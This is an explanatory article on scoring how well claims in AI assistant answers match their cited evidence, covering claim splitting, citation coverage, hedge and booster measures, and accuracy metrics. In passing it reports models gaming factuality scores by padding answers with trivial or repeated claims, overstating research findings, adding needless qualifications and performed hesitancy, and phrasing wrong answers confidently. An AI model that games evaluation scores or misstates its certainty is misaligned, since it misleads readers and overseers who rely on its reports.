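# Scoring How Well the Claims in AI Assistant Answers Are Supported by Evidence

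## What it means for an answer to claim more than its evidence supports

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often attach citations to their answers to factual questions. A citation does not guarantee that the source contains the statement, that the source is reliable, or that the statement is no stronger than the source supports. An answer overstates when its wording is stronger than the evidence justifies, and understates when it is more cautious than the evidence justifies. Researchers now build programs that look for both faults by comparing an answer with its evidence.

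The problem is older than chatbots. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them. Among releases where each type of exaggeration was possible, 40% gave more direct advice than the article, 33% made stronger causal claims from correlational data, and 36% made stronger inferences about humans from research on animals or cells. A replication with nearly the same title, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, found corresponding rates of 51%, 27% and 21%.

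Language models also overgeneralise when they summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared model-written summaries of medical articles with summaries by human experts. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. Those models date from March 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones hedge too much instead, at least on some tasks. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models revise paragraphs from published papers when asked to make them hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra added many qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported.

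### Four separate questions

Here, a claim is a single statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself. A claim can have four problems: it may be false, the cited source may not contain it, the source may be poor evidence, or the wording may be stronger than that evidence allows. People easily mistake a program that tests for one of these problems for one that tests for all four, so it helps to look at cases where a claim has only one of them.

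A claim can match its evidence and still be false. Suppose a large, well-run trial finds a benefit, and an answer reports the result with its margin of error. If chance gave the trial an unrepresentative sample, the claim is false, and nobody could tell by comparing the answer with the paper. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a claim may also match its cited guideline perfectly and be wrong because the guideline is out of date.

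In the same study, Zhang and colleagues put 222 clinical questions to fourteen models and required a word-for-word quote from a medical guideline for every claim. Some claims looked true but had the wrong passage attached. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended counselling a patient about daily low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to prevent a complication of pregnancy. The quote covered the aspirin but not when to start it. Only 37.1% of that model's claims had quotes that fully supported them. When a second model searched all the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%, so Opus 5 had read most of the missing evidence but not quoted it. The result also depends heavily on how much of the source the scorer counts as evidence.

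Relying on a bad source is a different problem from overstating what a source says. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a team invented a disease, bixonimania, and in early 2024 published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. Chatbots then described the disease as real. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in its log of AI incidents, describes a similar case involving a blog post that a journalist made up. A program that only checks whether a claim appears in the source would pass these answers. These claims were also false, but a claim based on a weak source need not be. "One unreviewed preprint reports a benefit" can be true, faithful to the preprint and suitably modest, even though the evidence is poor.

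An answer can also claim too much through its wording alone, even when it quotes a source accurately, because sources overstate too. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the claims in a research paper's abstract and introduction with the results in its body, and scores overstatement from 0 to 1. In one demonstration, the researchers took a finding about how a language model's numerical representations of sentences shift during training, and changed only the phrasing while keeping the evidence fixed. A version that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1, while one that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, since the paper contained measurements and plots but no proof. An assistant that copied the stronger sentence from an abstract would claim too much, even though the study is respectable and the effect may well be real.

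### A running example, and five kinds of overstatement

Suppose a randomised trial, which assigns people to a treatment or a placebo by chance, enrols 48 adults over 65 with insomnia. Their scores on a 21-point sleep scale improve by 2.1 points more with magnesium than with placebo. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.3 to 3.9 points. Someone asks an assistant about magnesium, and it answers, "Magnesium improves sleep. It is safe for everyone. You should take it every night." The only citation is to the trial, and it is attached to the first sentence.

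Wording can go beyond evidence like this in at least five ways.

| Kind | Wording the trial could bear | Wording that goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | A small trial suggests that magnesium may help | Magnesium is proven to help |
| Scope | It helped a group of over-65s with insomnia | It helps people sleep |
| Causation | It raised scores more than placebo did | It works by correcting a deficiency |
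| Size of effect | It added about 2 points on a 21-point scale | It greatly improves sleep |
| Advice | None from the trial alone | You should take it every night |

The most familiar way to overclaim is to express too much certainty. Writers adjust certainty with hedges ("may", "suggests") and boosters ("clearly", "proves"), but a sentence with neither still conveys certainty. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people how best to report a single statistically significant finding of medium size. Only 6% chose the bare form, "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare form in 52% of its responses.

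The bare form also widens a claim's scope. Linguists call "Magnesium improves sleep" a generic, meaning a present-tense generalisation with no "some" or "most" to limit it. Peters and colleagues had 432 people and two chatbots rate how widely research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale. Past-tense versions of the same conclusions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 lower. These shifts are modest, but they come from changing the tense or adding a word or two. Peters and Chin-Yee give a more drastic, real example. The original abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One model's summary said dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, which omits the doses and the 26 weeks and adds the claim that the drug is safe.

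Whether a causal claim overstates its evidence depends on the study's design as much as on the verb. Sumner and colleagues ranked causal wording by strength, from saying that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, to saying it "might increase" the risk, to saying it "increases" the risk. A survey supports only the weakest of these. The magnesium trial assigned its treatment at random, so the causal verb "improves" is justified, even if the sentence has other problems. The same three words would overstate the evidence if it came from a survey of supplement users, so no program can judge a causal claim from the verb alone.

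Effect size gets less attention, and the schemes that Sumner and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee, and Zhang and colleagues use have no separate category for it. Yet the trial's interval runs from under 2% of the sleep scale, a benefit nobody would notice, to nearly 19%, which might matter. The invented answer doesn't mention a size, so readers will assume one.

An answer can claim more than its evidence supports by turning a finding into advice. Peters and Chin-Yee quote an abstract whose results supported the use of a Mediterranean diet in heart patients. A model's summary changed this to the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". A recommendation also depends on a judgement about which benefits and harms matter, and no trial measures that.

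"It is safe for everyone" does not fit neatly into the table, because the trial as described has no safety results to exaggerate. Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, meaning that the claim makes a point the quote does not address. It is by far the most common shortfall in their data. For Claude Opus 5, they counted 347 additions, against 40 cases of inflated strength, 9 of inflated scope and 5 of correlation presented as cause. They treat an addition as a gap in coverage rather than an exaggeration, which is reasonable when the evidence may be a paragraph away from the quote. But when there is no evidence anywhere, asserting the claim without qualification is the most extreme way to overstate its support.

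Adding caveats does not necessarily fix an overstated claim. "Nobody can say whether magnesium has any effect" would understate the evidence from the invented trial. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's revisions for Liao and colleagues against the full papers. Where the model had withdrawn an author's claim outright, it was mostly correcting a real overstatement, but most of the extra qualifications they examined added nothing new for a careful reader.

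### From an answer to a score

Scoring an answer takes several steps. A program first splits the text into claims, three or more in the magnesium case, depending on whether "safe" and "for everyone" count separately. It then rates each claim's assertion strength, meaning how much the sentence commits its author to. A checker, which may be a small classifier or a large language model with a prompt, judges whether the cited passage supports the claim. Another step grades the evidence itself, since one trial of 48 people is weaker evidence than several large trials. The gap is the difference between the strength of the wording and the strength of the evidence. The last step evaluates the argument as a whole, asking whether "you" should take magnesium nightly even if it did improve sleep and were safe.

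Mistakes accumulate across steps. If each of six steps were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all six would be right for only about 53% of claims.

### How to read the accuracy figures

To test such a program, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels, which are people's own judgements of support, or check whether it finds faults they have planted in texts. Liao and colleagues planted qualifications that had no basis in the source material, and their program caught 97% of them. It also wrongly flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and legitimate limitations planted alongside them.

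Recall is the share of real faults that a program catches, here 97%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it correctly leaves alone, here 94%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and it depends on how common the fault is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are faulty. The program flags 97 of the faulty sentences and 54 of the 900 sound ones, so its precision is 97 out of 151, or 64%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are faulty, precision drops to about 25%, even though the program's recall and specificity haven't changed. Anyone who wants to use a checker on answers that are mostly sound should look at precision first, and should remember that planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

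Many checkers return a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly picked faulty claim gets a worse score than a randomly picked sound one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUROC means a good cut-off may exist, but someone still has to find it.

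Human labels need testing too, because people disagree about support. Raw agreement flatters them when one label dominates. If two people each call 90% of claims "supported" and choose which ones at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes that luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than luck, and 1 means perfect agreement. If those two people actually agreed on 91% of claims, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is mediocre. Sumner and colleagues also report 91% raw agreement, but their average kappa is 0.88, so luck explains much less of their agreement.

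Kappa is most useful when it compares a program with people and people with each other. On 70 cases from the clinical study, two human annotators had a kappa of 0.853 with each other, and the model judge (a language model prompted to grade text) had 0.858 with one of them and 0.810 with the other. On that sample, the judge agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other. However, both annotators helped write the paper and may have shared an understanding of "support" that outsiders would not.

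Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among any number of raters, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones. James and colleagues report an alpha of 0.62 between their automated overstatement scores and two human evaluators across 30 claims. That is decent agreement on a question of degree, but the sample is very small.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The usual version, Pearson correlation, ignores any constant difference between them. A checker whose overstatement scores were all 0.3 too high would correlate perfectly with the correct scores, even though it made every claim look worse than it is. James and colleagues therefore also use the concordance correlation coefficient, which falls when scores are systematically too high or too low.

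Calibration measures how well probabilities match outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a checker that reports how likely a claim is to be unsupported, and to an assistant's confidence in its own answers. A well-calibrated assistant can still overstate. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% internal confidence and gets exactly 35 right, which is perfect calibration, but words every answer as "The answer is X," so the user never sees its doubt. DeVilling prefers to measure the ratio of the confidence a sentence expresses to the evidence behind it, which requires a way to estimate confidence from the wording.

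## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

Most scoring programs judge an answer claim by claim, because an answer about magnesium might be right about sleep and wrong about safety. If an answer is split into T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its score is S/T. Researchers call this share factual precision, which differs from the precision of a checker's flags.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives a short history of the approach. FActScore (2023) split model-written biographies into "atomic facts", statements that each carry one piece of information. SAFE (2024) covered other topics, rewrote vague references and discarded claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) dropped the relevance step because its developers thought it removed too many checkable claims, and extracted only claims that a reader could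 verify.

### From sentences to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a program that extracts claims in stages. Ordinary software first splits the answer into sentences. A language model then reads each sentence with the question and some surrounding text, and removes anything that can't be verified. Next, the model looks for ambiguity. For example, "They will update the policy next year" can't be checked until it's clear who "they" are, which policy is meant and which year. If the context doesn't make this clear, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Otherwise, the model rewrites the sentence as one or more claims that make sense on their own.

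It is hard to say how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing this by adding the missing context and seeing whether the verdict changes. In their example, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations. The bare claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might look false to a checker that finds his views on healthcare. They ran four splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot. For roughly a fifth of each splitter's claims, the fuller version got a different verdict or wasn't supported by the evidence found for the short version. In medicine, the missing context is often a dose, a population or a length of treatment.

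For the magnesium answer, a splitter only has to replace "it" and "you":

1. Magnesium improves sleep.
2. Magnesium is safe for everyone.
3. The person asking should take magnesium every night.

A more aggressive splitter might add "Magnesium is safe" and "The person asking should take magnesium". If the evidence supports only the claim about sleep, the score falls from 1/3 to 1/5, although the answer hasn't changed. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that repeatedly splitting a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California eventually yields "California exists".

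Keeping claims larger also causes problems, because one wrong detail can make a whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One older program separates the population from the date and the exclusion. VeriScore keeps everything together, so the whole claim fails if the year is wrong. TriQua attaches the date and exclusion to the main statement as labelled qualifiers and scores each part. On 157 biographies, its scores tracked human scores closely, but so did those of the two older programs, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 for all three.

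### Which claims need evidence

Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences from the Copilot answers as containing a checkable claim or not. The labelers' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. With GPT-4o doing the extraction, SAFE extracted claims from over 93% of the sentences that the labelers said contained none, while VeriScore skipped 32% of the sentences that did contain one. Claimify made fewer errors overall.

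A filter for checkable claims can also remove the sentences that matter most for detecting overstatement. Metropolitansky and Larson treat a recommendation as unverifiable, so "You should take it every night" could be removed before any checker reads it, and the answer's boldest sentence would not lower its score. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, filters out speculative statements. That is sensible for its purpose, but doing the same to an assistant's answer would remove the hedged sentences and make the answer look more assertive than it was.

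A checkable claim doesn't always need a citation. Few readers want a source for "Paris is the capital of France". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that search the web and write long cited reports. It uses a model to judge whether each sentence needs a citation, and drops the sentences that don't.

### Which text a citation covers

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to read citations from a report's formatting code. Because writers often put one citation at the end of several sentences drawn from the same source, the paper applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A narrower rule would apply the citation only to the sentence containing it.

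The choice affects the unsupported-citation rate, which is the share of claim-citation pairs that a checker judges unsupported. Suppose a lenient checker accepts that the magnesium trial supports "Magnesium improves sleep" but rejects the other two claims.

| Position of the citation | Rule | Pairs checked | Unsupported-citation rate | Claims with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first sentence | Either | 1 | 0% | 2 |
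| After the last sentence | Covers earlier uncited sentences | 3 | 67% | 0 |
| After the last sentence | Covers its own sentence only | 1 | 100% | 2 |

The original answer, with its citation after the first sentence, gets a perfect 0% under both rules because the calculation leaves out two of its three claims. An unsupported-citation rate is therefore hard to interpret without a count of the uncited claims that needed a source.

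The broader rule can also raise the rate of unsupported sentences. For example, ten passages might each have three sentences and a citation at the end, with sources that support nine of the ten final sentences but only 12 of the 20 earlier ones. The rate would be 1/10, or 10%, under the narrow rule and 9/30, or 30%, under the broader one.

Hirsch and colleagues have a model infer from the meaning which citations belong to a sentence, instead of using either rule. On 50 sentences, their whole procedure matched the final human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. Two people working separately had a kappa of 0.71 with each other. The labels also cover whether the evidence supports the sentence, so these figures don't show how often the model assigned citations correctly.

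### How much the splitter changes the score

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) ran three splitters on the same 300 medical answers, which a model had written by expanding doctors' replies on Reddit. It then checked the claims in several ways, including against GPT-4o's own knowledge and against a collection of medical texts.

| Splitter | Claims per answer | Score from GPT-4o's knowledge | Score from medical texts |
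|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 65% |

The 50-point spread in GPT-4o's column comes almost entirely from how the answers were split. FActScore's method produced many fragments that nobody could look up, such as "I spoke to your doctor", and GPT-4o tended to mark these false. A medical model that accepted most of the fragments gave FActScore's claims 84%. VeriScore found no claims in 44 of the answers, and the researchers left those answers out of its average. Such a score means little unless its publisher names both the splitter and the checker.

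Splitting doesn't reliably make verdicts more accurate either. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports gains on five benchmarks, from 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already simple to 25.8 on complex scientific ones. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, found large losses when they forced claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, and checking the evidence again against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the slots lowered accuracy, this second check recovered about half the loss. The results are compatible because CREDENCE splits a compound claim into complete statements, while a slot holding only a date or a place means little alone.

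Cost pushes developers towards weaker models for splitting answers into claims. In tests for *Peerify*, GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 at extracting claims, on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the small model Qwen3-4B scored 0.707. *Peerify* still uses Qwen3-4B, partly because extraction takes so many model calls.

### Lost hedges and conditions

Suppose the assistant had written a more careful sentence: "In older adults with insomnia, magnesium may improve sleep slightly." A crude splitter could turn this into "Magnesium improves sleep" and "Some older adults have insomnia". The first claim leaves out "may", "slightly" and the limit to older adults with insomnia. A strict checker would flag it as an overstatement, though the assistant never made it, while a lenient checker would pass it without giving the assistant credit for its caution.

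Extractors sometimes drop the conditions attached to a claim. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four people examine 451 facts that SAFE's extractor had drawn from model answers. They judged 12.68% incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one answer said the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted fact included only the drop and not the condition. Huang and colleagues describe a case in which a sentence began "If the tests are rare or uncommon" and FActScore's method extracted "The tests are rare", turning a supposition into a fact.

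The annotators for *VeriFact* had no separate category for claims that had lost a hedge. The nearest evidence comes from memory tools, which extract standalone facts from conversations for an assistant to use later. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) put a hedged remark about a user's access rights in ten constructed cases. Both commercial tools tested rewrote it as a confident fact every time, while a store that kept the original words never did. Ten cases built by one researcher can't show how often claim splitters drop hedges, but the task is similar enough to make the risk plausible.

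One safeguard is to test whether the original sentence entails each extracted claim, meaning that a careful reader of the sentence would conclude that the claim is true. "May improve" does not entail "improves", so a strict test rejects a claim that drops the "may". In Metropolitansky and Larson's test of this kind, 99% of the claims from Claimify and VeriScore passed, compared with 97% for SAFE and 89% for a fourth splitter.

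The test cannot detect when a claim has lost a booster, a word such as "proven" that strengthens it. "Magnesium is proven to improve sleep" entails "Magnesium improves sleep", so the claim passes even though it omits the word that overstated the evidence. Detecting the omission requires testing whether the extracted claims entail the original. *DecMetrics* (2025) does this by joining the claims back together and estimating how likely they are to entail it. For measuring overstatement, it is simpler to keep the full sentence beside each claim and rate the strength of the sentence's wording.

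### Conclusions cut off from their reasons

An answer might say, "Magnesium helped people in a trial, so you should take it every night." A splitter can return the trial result and the advice as two claims and drop the "so". A checker may then find support for the result, and perhaps a web page that gives the same advice, without testing whether the result justifies the advice.

Liu and colleagues found that SAFE's extractor missed an average of 1.24 links of time, cause or condition per answer, while extracting about 24.5 facts. Their own program adds each missing link as a fact. *VeriTrail* (2025) similarly splits "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" into the acquisitions and their connection to the expansion, and rates the claim fully supported only if the evidence backs both. This is stricter than an average, which would give the claim a score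 of one half if the connection were invented.

Evidence may support every piece of a claim without supporting the whole claim. Dey and Collomosse describe "patchwork" cases in which different documents each support one part of a claim but don't describe the same event. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed that guarantees a split will preserve a claim's truth. It also warns that a split that preserves truth may still change what a reader would infer.

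### How trivial claims raise the average

The three claims in the magnesium answer score 33% if the evidence supports only the one about sleep. Adding seven obvious statements, such as "Magnesium is a mineral" and "People need sleep", raises the score to 8/10, or 80%, even though the advice and the safety claim are still unsupported. Splitters can also create this padding. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a rubric against splitting "James was born in 1998" into "James was born" and "1998 exists".

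*Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect with biographies. A model's normal biographies had a FActScore of 54%. A version tuned to write obvious statements scored 83%, and one tuned to repeat easy statements scored 78%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) found other ways that models exploit such scores when developers train on them.

Core filters the claims before checking. It removes any claim that another selected claim already entails, and gives each remaining claim a weight:

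weight = −log(probability that the claim is true, given only obvious facts about the subject)

With natural logarithms, a claim that is 99% likely to be true of anybody has a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of about 4.6. The filter favours claims with high weights and drops those that follow from the obvious facts. With the filter, the normal biographies scored 50%, the obvious ones 36% and the repetitive ones 22%.

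The filter solves only part of the problem. When Huang and colleagues applied it to their medical answers, it removed about 40% of the claims, valid and invalid at about the same rate. A true and informative claim can also be irrelevant to the question. Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that answered at length. A count of unsupported claims is harder to improve by padding. Padding raises the magnesium answer's precision from 33% to 80%, but the number of unsupported claims stays at two.

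## Measuring how strongly a claim is worded

Assertion strength depends only on wording. "Magnesium improves sleep" is equally assertive whether one small trial or fifty large ones support it, so a program can rate its strength without access to the evidence. The program needs the original sentence, however, because extracting a claim can drop words such as "may" or "proven".

### Counting hedges and boosters

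The simplest method uses a list of hedges and a list of boosters. A program counts how often a text uses words from each list and divides each count by the number of sentences. This takes almost no computing power, and anyone can see where a score came from. Some lists also give each phrase a weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses surveys in which people rated how confident various hedges sound, and sets each phrase's weight to its average rating.

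Even a good list misses a lot. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, studied 2,167 scientific findings that people had labelled for certainty, and found that hedges only partly explained the labels. In the magnesium answer, for example, "Magnesium improves sleep" and "It is safe for everyone" contain no words from either list, so a program that counts listed words would find nothing in them. Such a program can also mistake a strong claim for a hedged one. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, classes "should" as a possible sign of weak inference, as in "The parcel should be there by now". A program that only matches words can't tell this use from the advice in "You should take it every night", so it could count the boldest sentence in the answer as the only hedged one.

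Much of a sentence's strength can also lie outside the listed words. Bakhshi's invented example of an overstatement opens with the booster "Without question" and then says that sleep deprivation "destroys" people's ability to remember new things, in every kind of thinking. Deleting the booster would leave most of the exaggeration.

Some hedges don't weaken any claim. Bakhshi compared 225 argumentative texts, 75 each by human experts, human non-experts and language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and distinguished genuine markers from performed hesitancy. Genuine markers tie a claim to some evidence or degree of likelihood, as in "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy." Performed hesitancy sounds humble without identifying what is uncertain. Examples include calling a question "deeply nuanced" and writing "It depends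 on how one defines causation" without then giving a definition.

| Markers per sentence | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Total | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.356 |

Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' texts as in the experts'. A counter that doesn't separate it from genuine hesitancy would therefore score the models as slightly more cautious than the experts, even though the models used fewer genuine markers. An assistant could raise its hedge count by putting "Sleep is a complex topic" before "You should take it every night" without weakening the advice.

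The totals are only a rough stand-in for a hedge count, because Bakhshi's genuine markers include words like "certainly". A language model labeled the markers, and Bakhshi did not check its labels against human coders. The prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have encouraged it. The essays were about 1,500 words long, so short factual answers may contain much less performed hesitancy.

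### Classifiers trained on people's ratings

A classifier reads the whole sentence or passage and returns a number. Researchers build one by collecting people's ratings of how certain or assertive texts sound, then training a model to predict those ratings. Pei and Jurgens trained SciBERT, a small language model for scientific text, to score each sentence's certainty from 1 to 6. Such models are cheap to run. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes another small model that runs on a local machine at almost no cost and matched human ratings of hedged sentences much more closely than prompted language models did.

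Classifiers tend to be much less accurate on kinds of text they were not trained on. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, had 14 coders rate the assertiveness of 800 texts from five sources, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and Pei and Jurgens's scientific findings. Pei and Jurgens's classifier had a squared error of 0.83 on the scientific findings, its training source, and between 1.56 and 2.31 on the other four. The error of a much larger Llama model stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 on each source, even when the researchers left that source out of its training.

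They also compared their best GPT-4o classifier's scores with ratings from 467 Americans, who read explanations that a model had written in less assertive, ordinary and more assertive versions. The rank correlation was 0.59 overall, 0.37 among the more assertive versions and only 0.05 among the less assertive ones. Correlations usually fall when the range of scores narrows, but 0.05 means the classifier was close to useless for ranking the cautious texts, even though it could distinguish cautious writing from confident writing. This matters most when the evidence is weak, because the scorer then has to distinguish a sentence with enough hedging from one with slightly too little.

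The human ratings are noisy too. On the 800 texts, a typical coder's scores correlated at about 0.7 with the group average. A classifier can learn how a passage sounds to people on average, but individual readers may judge it differently.

### Asking a model judge

A model judge receives instructions, a few scored examples and a sentence, and returns a number, so it needs no training data of its own. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate assertiveness from 0 to 1. In their prompt, a sentence saying someone "was probably born in Épinal" scores 0.689, one that puts the odds at "about even" scores 0.506, and "The answer is 100" scores 1.

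The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on 300 short sentences, but only 0.63 on 759 longer texts. The short test was easier because the researchers inserted a known hedge into each sentence and compared the judge's score with people's ratings of that hedge. Longer texts mix hedged and unhedged statements, and their tone also counts, so the lower figure is a better guide to how well the judge scores whole paragraphs of an assistant's answer.

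Small changes in the set-up can greatly affect the results. With a cheaper judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the correlation on short sentences was 0.44 when each sentence went in a separate request and 0.83 when they went in batches of twenty. Batching made almost no difference for the stronger model.

The scored examples are not always consistent. The sentence about Épinal, which uses "probably", scores 0.689, while a scientific sentence about some losses that "are likely to play key roles" in evolution scores 0.267. Few readers would see such a large difference in strength between "probably" and "likely", and the prompt gives no rule that explains it.

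Plain statements are also hard to score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts its judge to score any sentence without hedges towards 100, the top of its scale. "Magnesium improves sleep" would therefore score almost as high as "Magnesium is proven beyond doubt to improve sleep". A scale like this detects missing hedges well but is poor at detecting added boosters such as "proven beyond doubt".

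Both prompts also give high scores to firm admissions of ignorance. Gani and colleagues' example "not enough information" gets the full 1. Such scores make sense as measures of how firmly a sentence is worded, but a program that treated them as signs of overstatement would penalise an assistant for describing a gap in the evidence. For example, "Nobody has tested magnesium in children" is a firm statement, but it makes no claim about whether magnesium works. The prompt has to specify which claim to rate, here that magnesium helps children, and the judge should then give the sentence a low score.

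### Scope, causation and advice

These scores capture little about how widely a claim applies or whether it asserts a cause. "Magnesium was linked to better sleep in one survey" and "Magnesium causes better sleep" both lack hedges, so a judge following the *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* prompt would score both near 100. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) define overclaiming as overstating a claim's scope, exclusivity or certainty, but they measure only certainty because they found no dedicated measure of overclaiming.

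A program can check scope separately. "Was effective in this trial" reports one result, while "is effective" extends it to other people and to the future. The clues are tense, quantifiers such as "some" and "everyone", and any stated population, dose or duration. Tense matters because readers surveyed by Peters and colleagues judged a past-tense conclusion to be narrower than a present-tense one. A judge could record the population, dose and duration given in each sentence, and treat the claim as unlimited in any respect the sentence leaves out. This would have caught the summary that Peters and Chin-Yee found, which omitted a drug trial's doses and its 26-week duration.

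Causal wording is easier to rank because its strength often depends on the verb. On Sumner and colleagues' scale, "linked to" ranks at the bottom and "causes" at the top, along with verbs such as "improves", "cuts" and "boosts", which also assert a cause. A verb list will still miss some causal claims, such as "People who take magnesium sleep better". This sentence only reports a difference between groups, but many readers will take it to mean that magnesium is the reason.

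Certainty and causation can also pull in opposite directions. Changing "is linked to better sleep" to "may improve sleep" adds a hedge, so a hedge counter records more caution. Yet the new sentence raises the possibility of a cause, which the old one did not. A single strength score hides this trade, so it is better to keep a separate rating for each dimension. For the magnesium answer, the ratings might look like this:

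| Dimension | "Magnesium improves sleep" | "It is safe for everyone" | "You should take it every night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High: no hedge | High: no hedge | High: no hedge |
| Scope | High: no limit on people or dose | Highest: "everyone" | Mixed: one person, but no end date |
| Causation | High: "improves" | High: denies that it causes harm | Implied: it will help |
| Size of effect | Not stated | High: rules out serious harm | Implied: enough to be worth taking |
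| Advice | None | Weak: suggests permission | High: "should" |

Certainty alone can't distinguish the three sentences. The other rows show that the second has the broadest scope and the third goes furthest in giving advice. Some cells are debatable, especially those that depend on what a sentence implies, so raters would need written rules to fill them in consistently.

### How readers respond to confident wording

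The ratings matter because people act on wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first measured how often confident answers were wrong. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o and two Llama models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and used examples to prompt the models to express certainty or doubt. Three people per language rated GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, and their majority vote determined whether each phrase was classed as weak, moderate or strong. Agreement among the raters was modest, with a kappa between 0.26 in Mandarin and 0.45 in English.

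Averaged over the five languages, 15.22% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The paper's formula defines this figure as the probability that a strongly worded answer is wrong, although one sentence in the paper describes it as a share of all responses. In English the rate was 11.26%, and 42% of the answers with a marker were strongly worded, so answers that were both strongly worded and wrong made up only about 5% of GPT-4o's English answers with a marker.

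GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, while each Llama model's accuracy was about the same whatever its wording. These are old models, and GPT-4o produced a marker in only 29% of its English responses. The analysis excluded the rest. The results describe how the models use confident phrases when prompted to, rather than how they normally write.

In the second part, 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese saw hard geography questions, half of them in English. With each question, they saw the start of an AI response, such as "It is most likely", but not the answer. They chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer later. On average, they relied on strongly worded responses 65.42% of the time, from 54.54% in French to 78.91% in Japanese.

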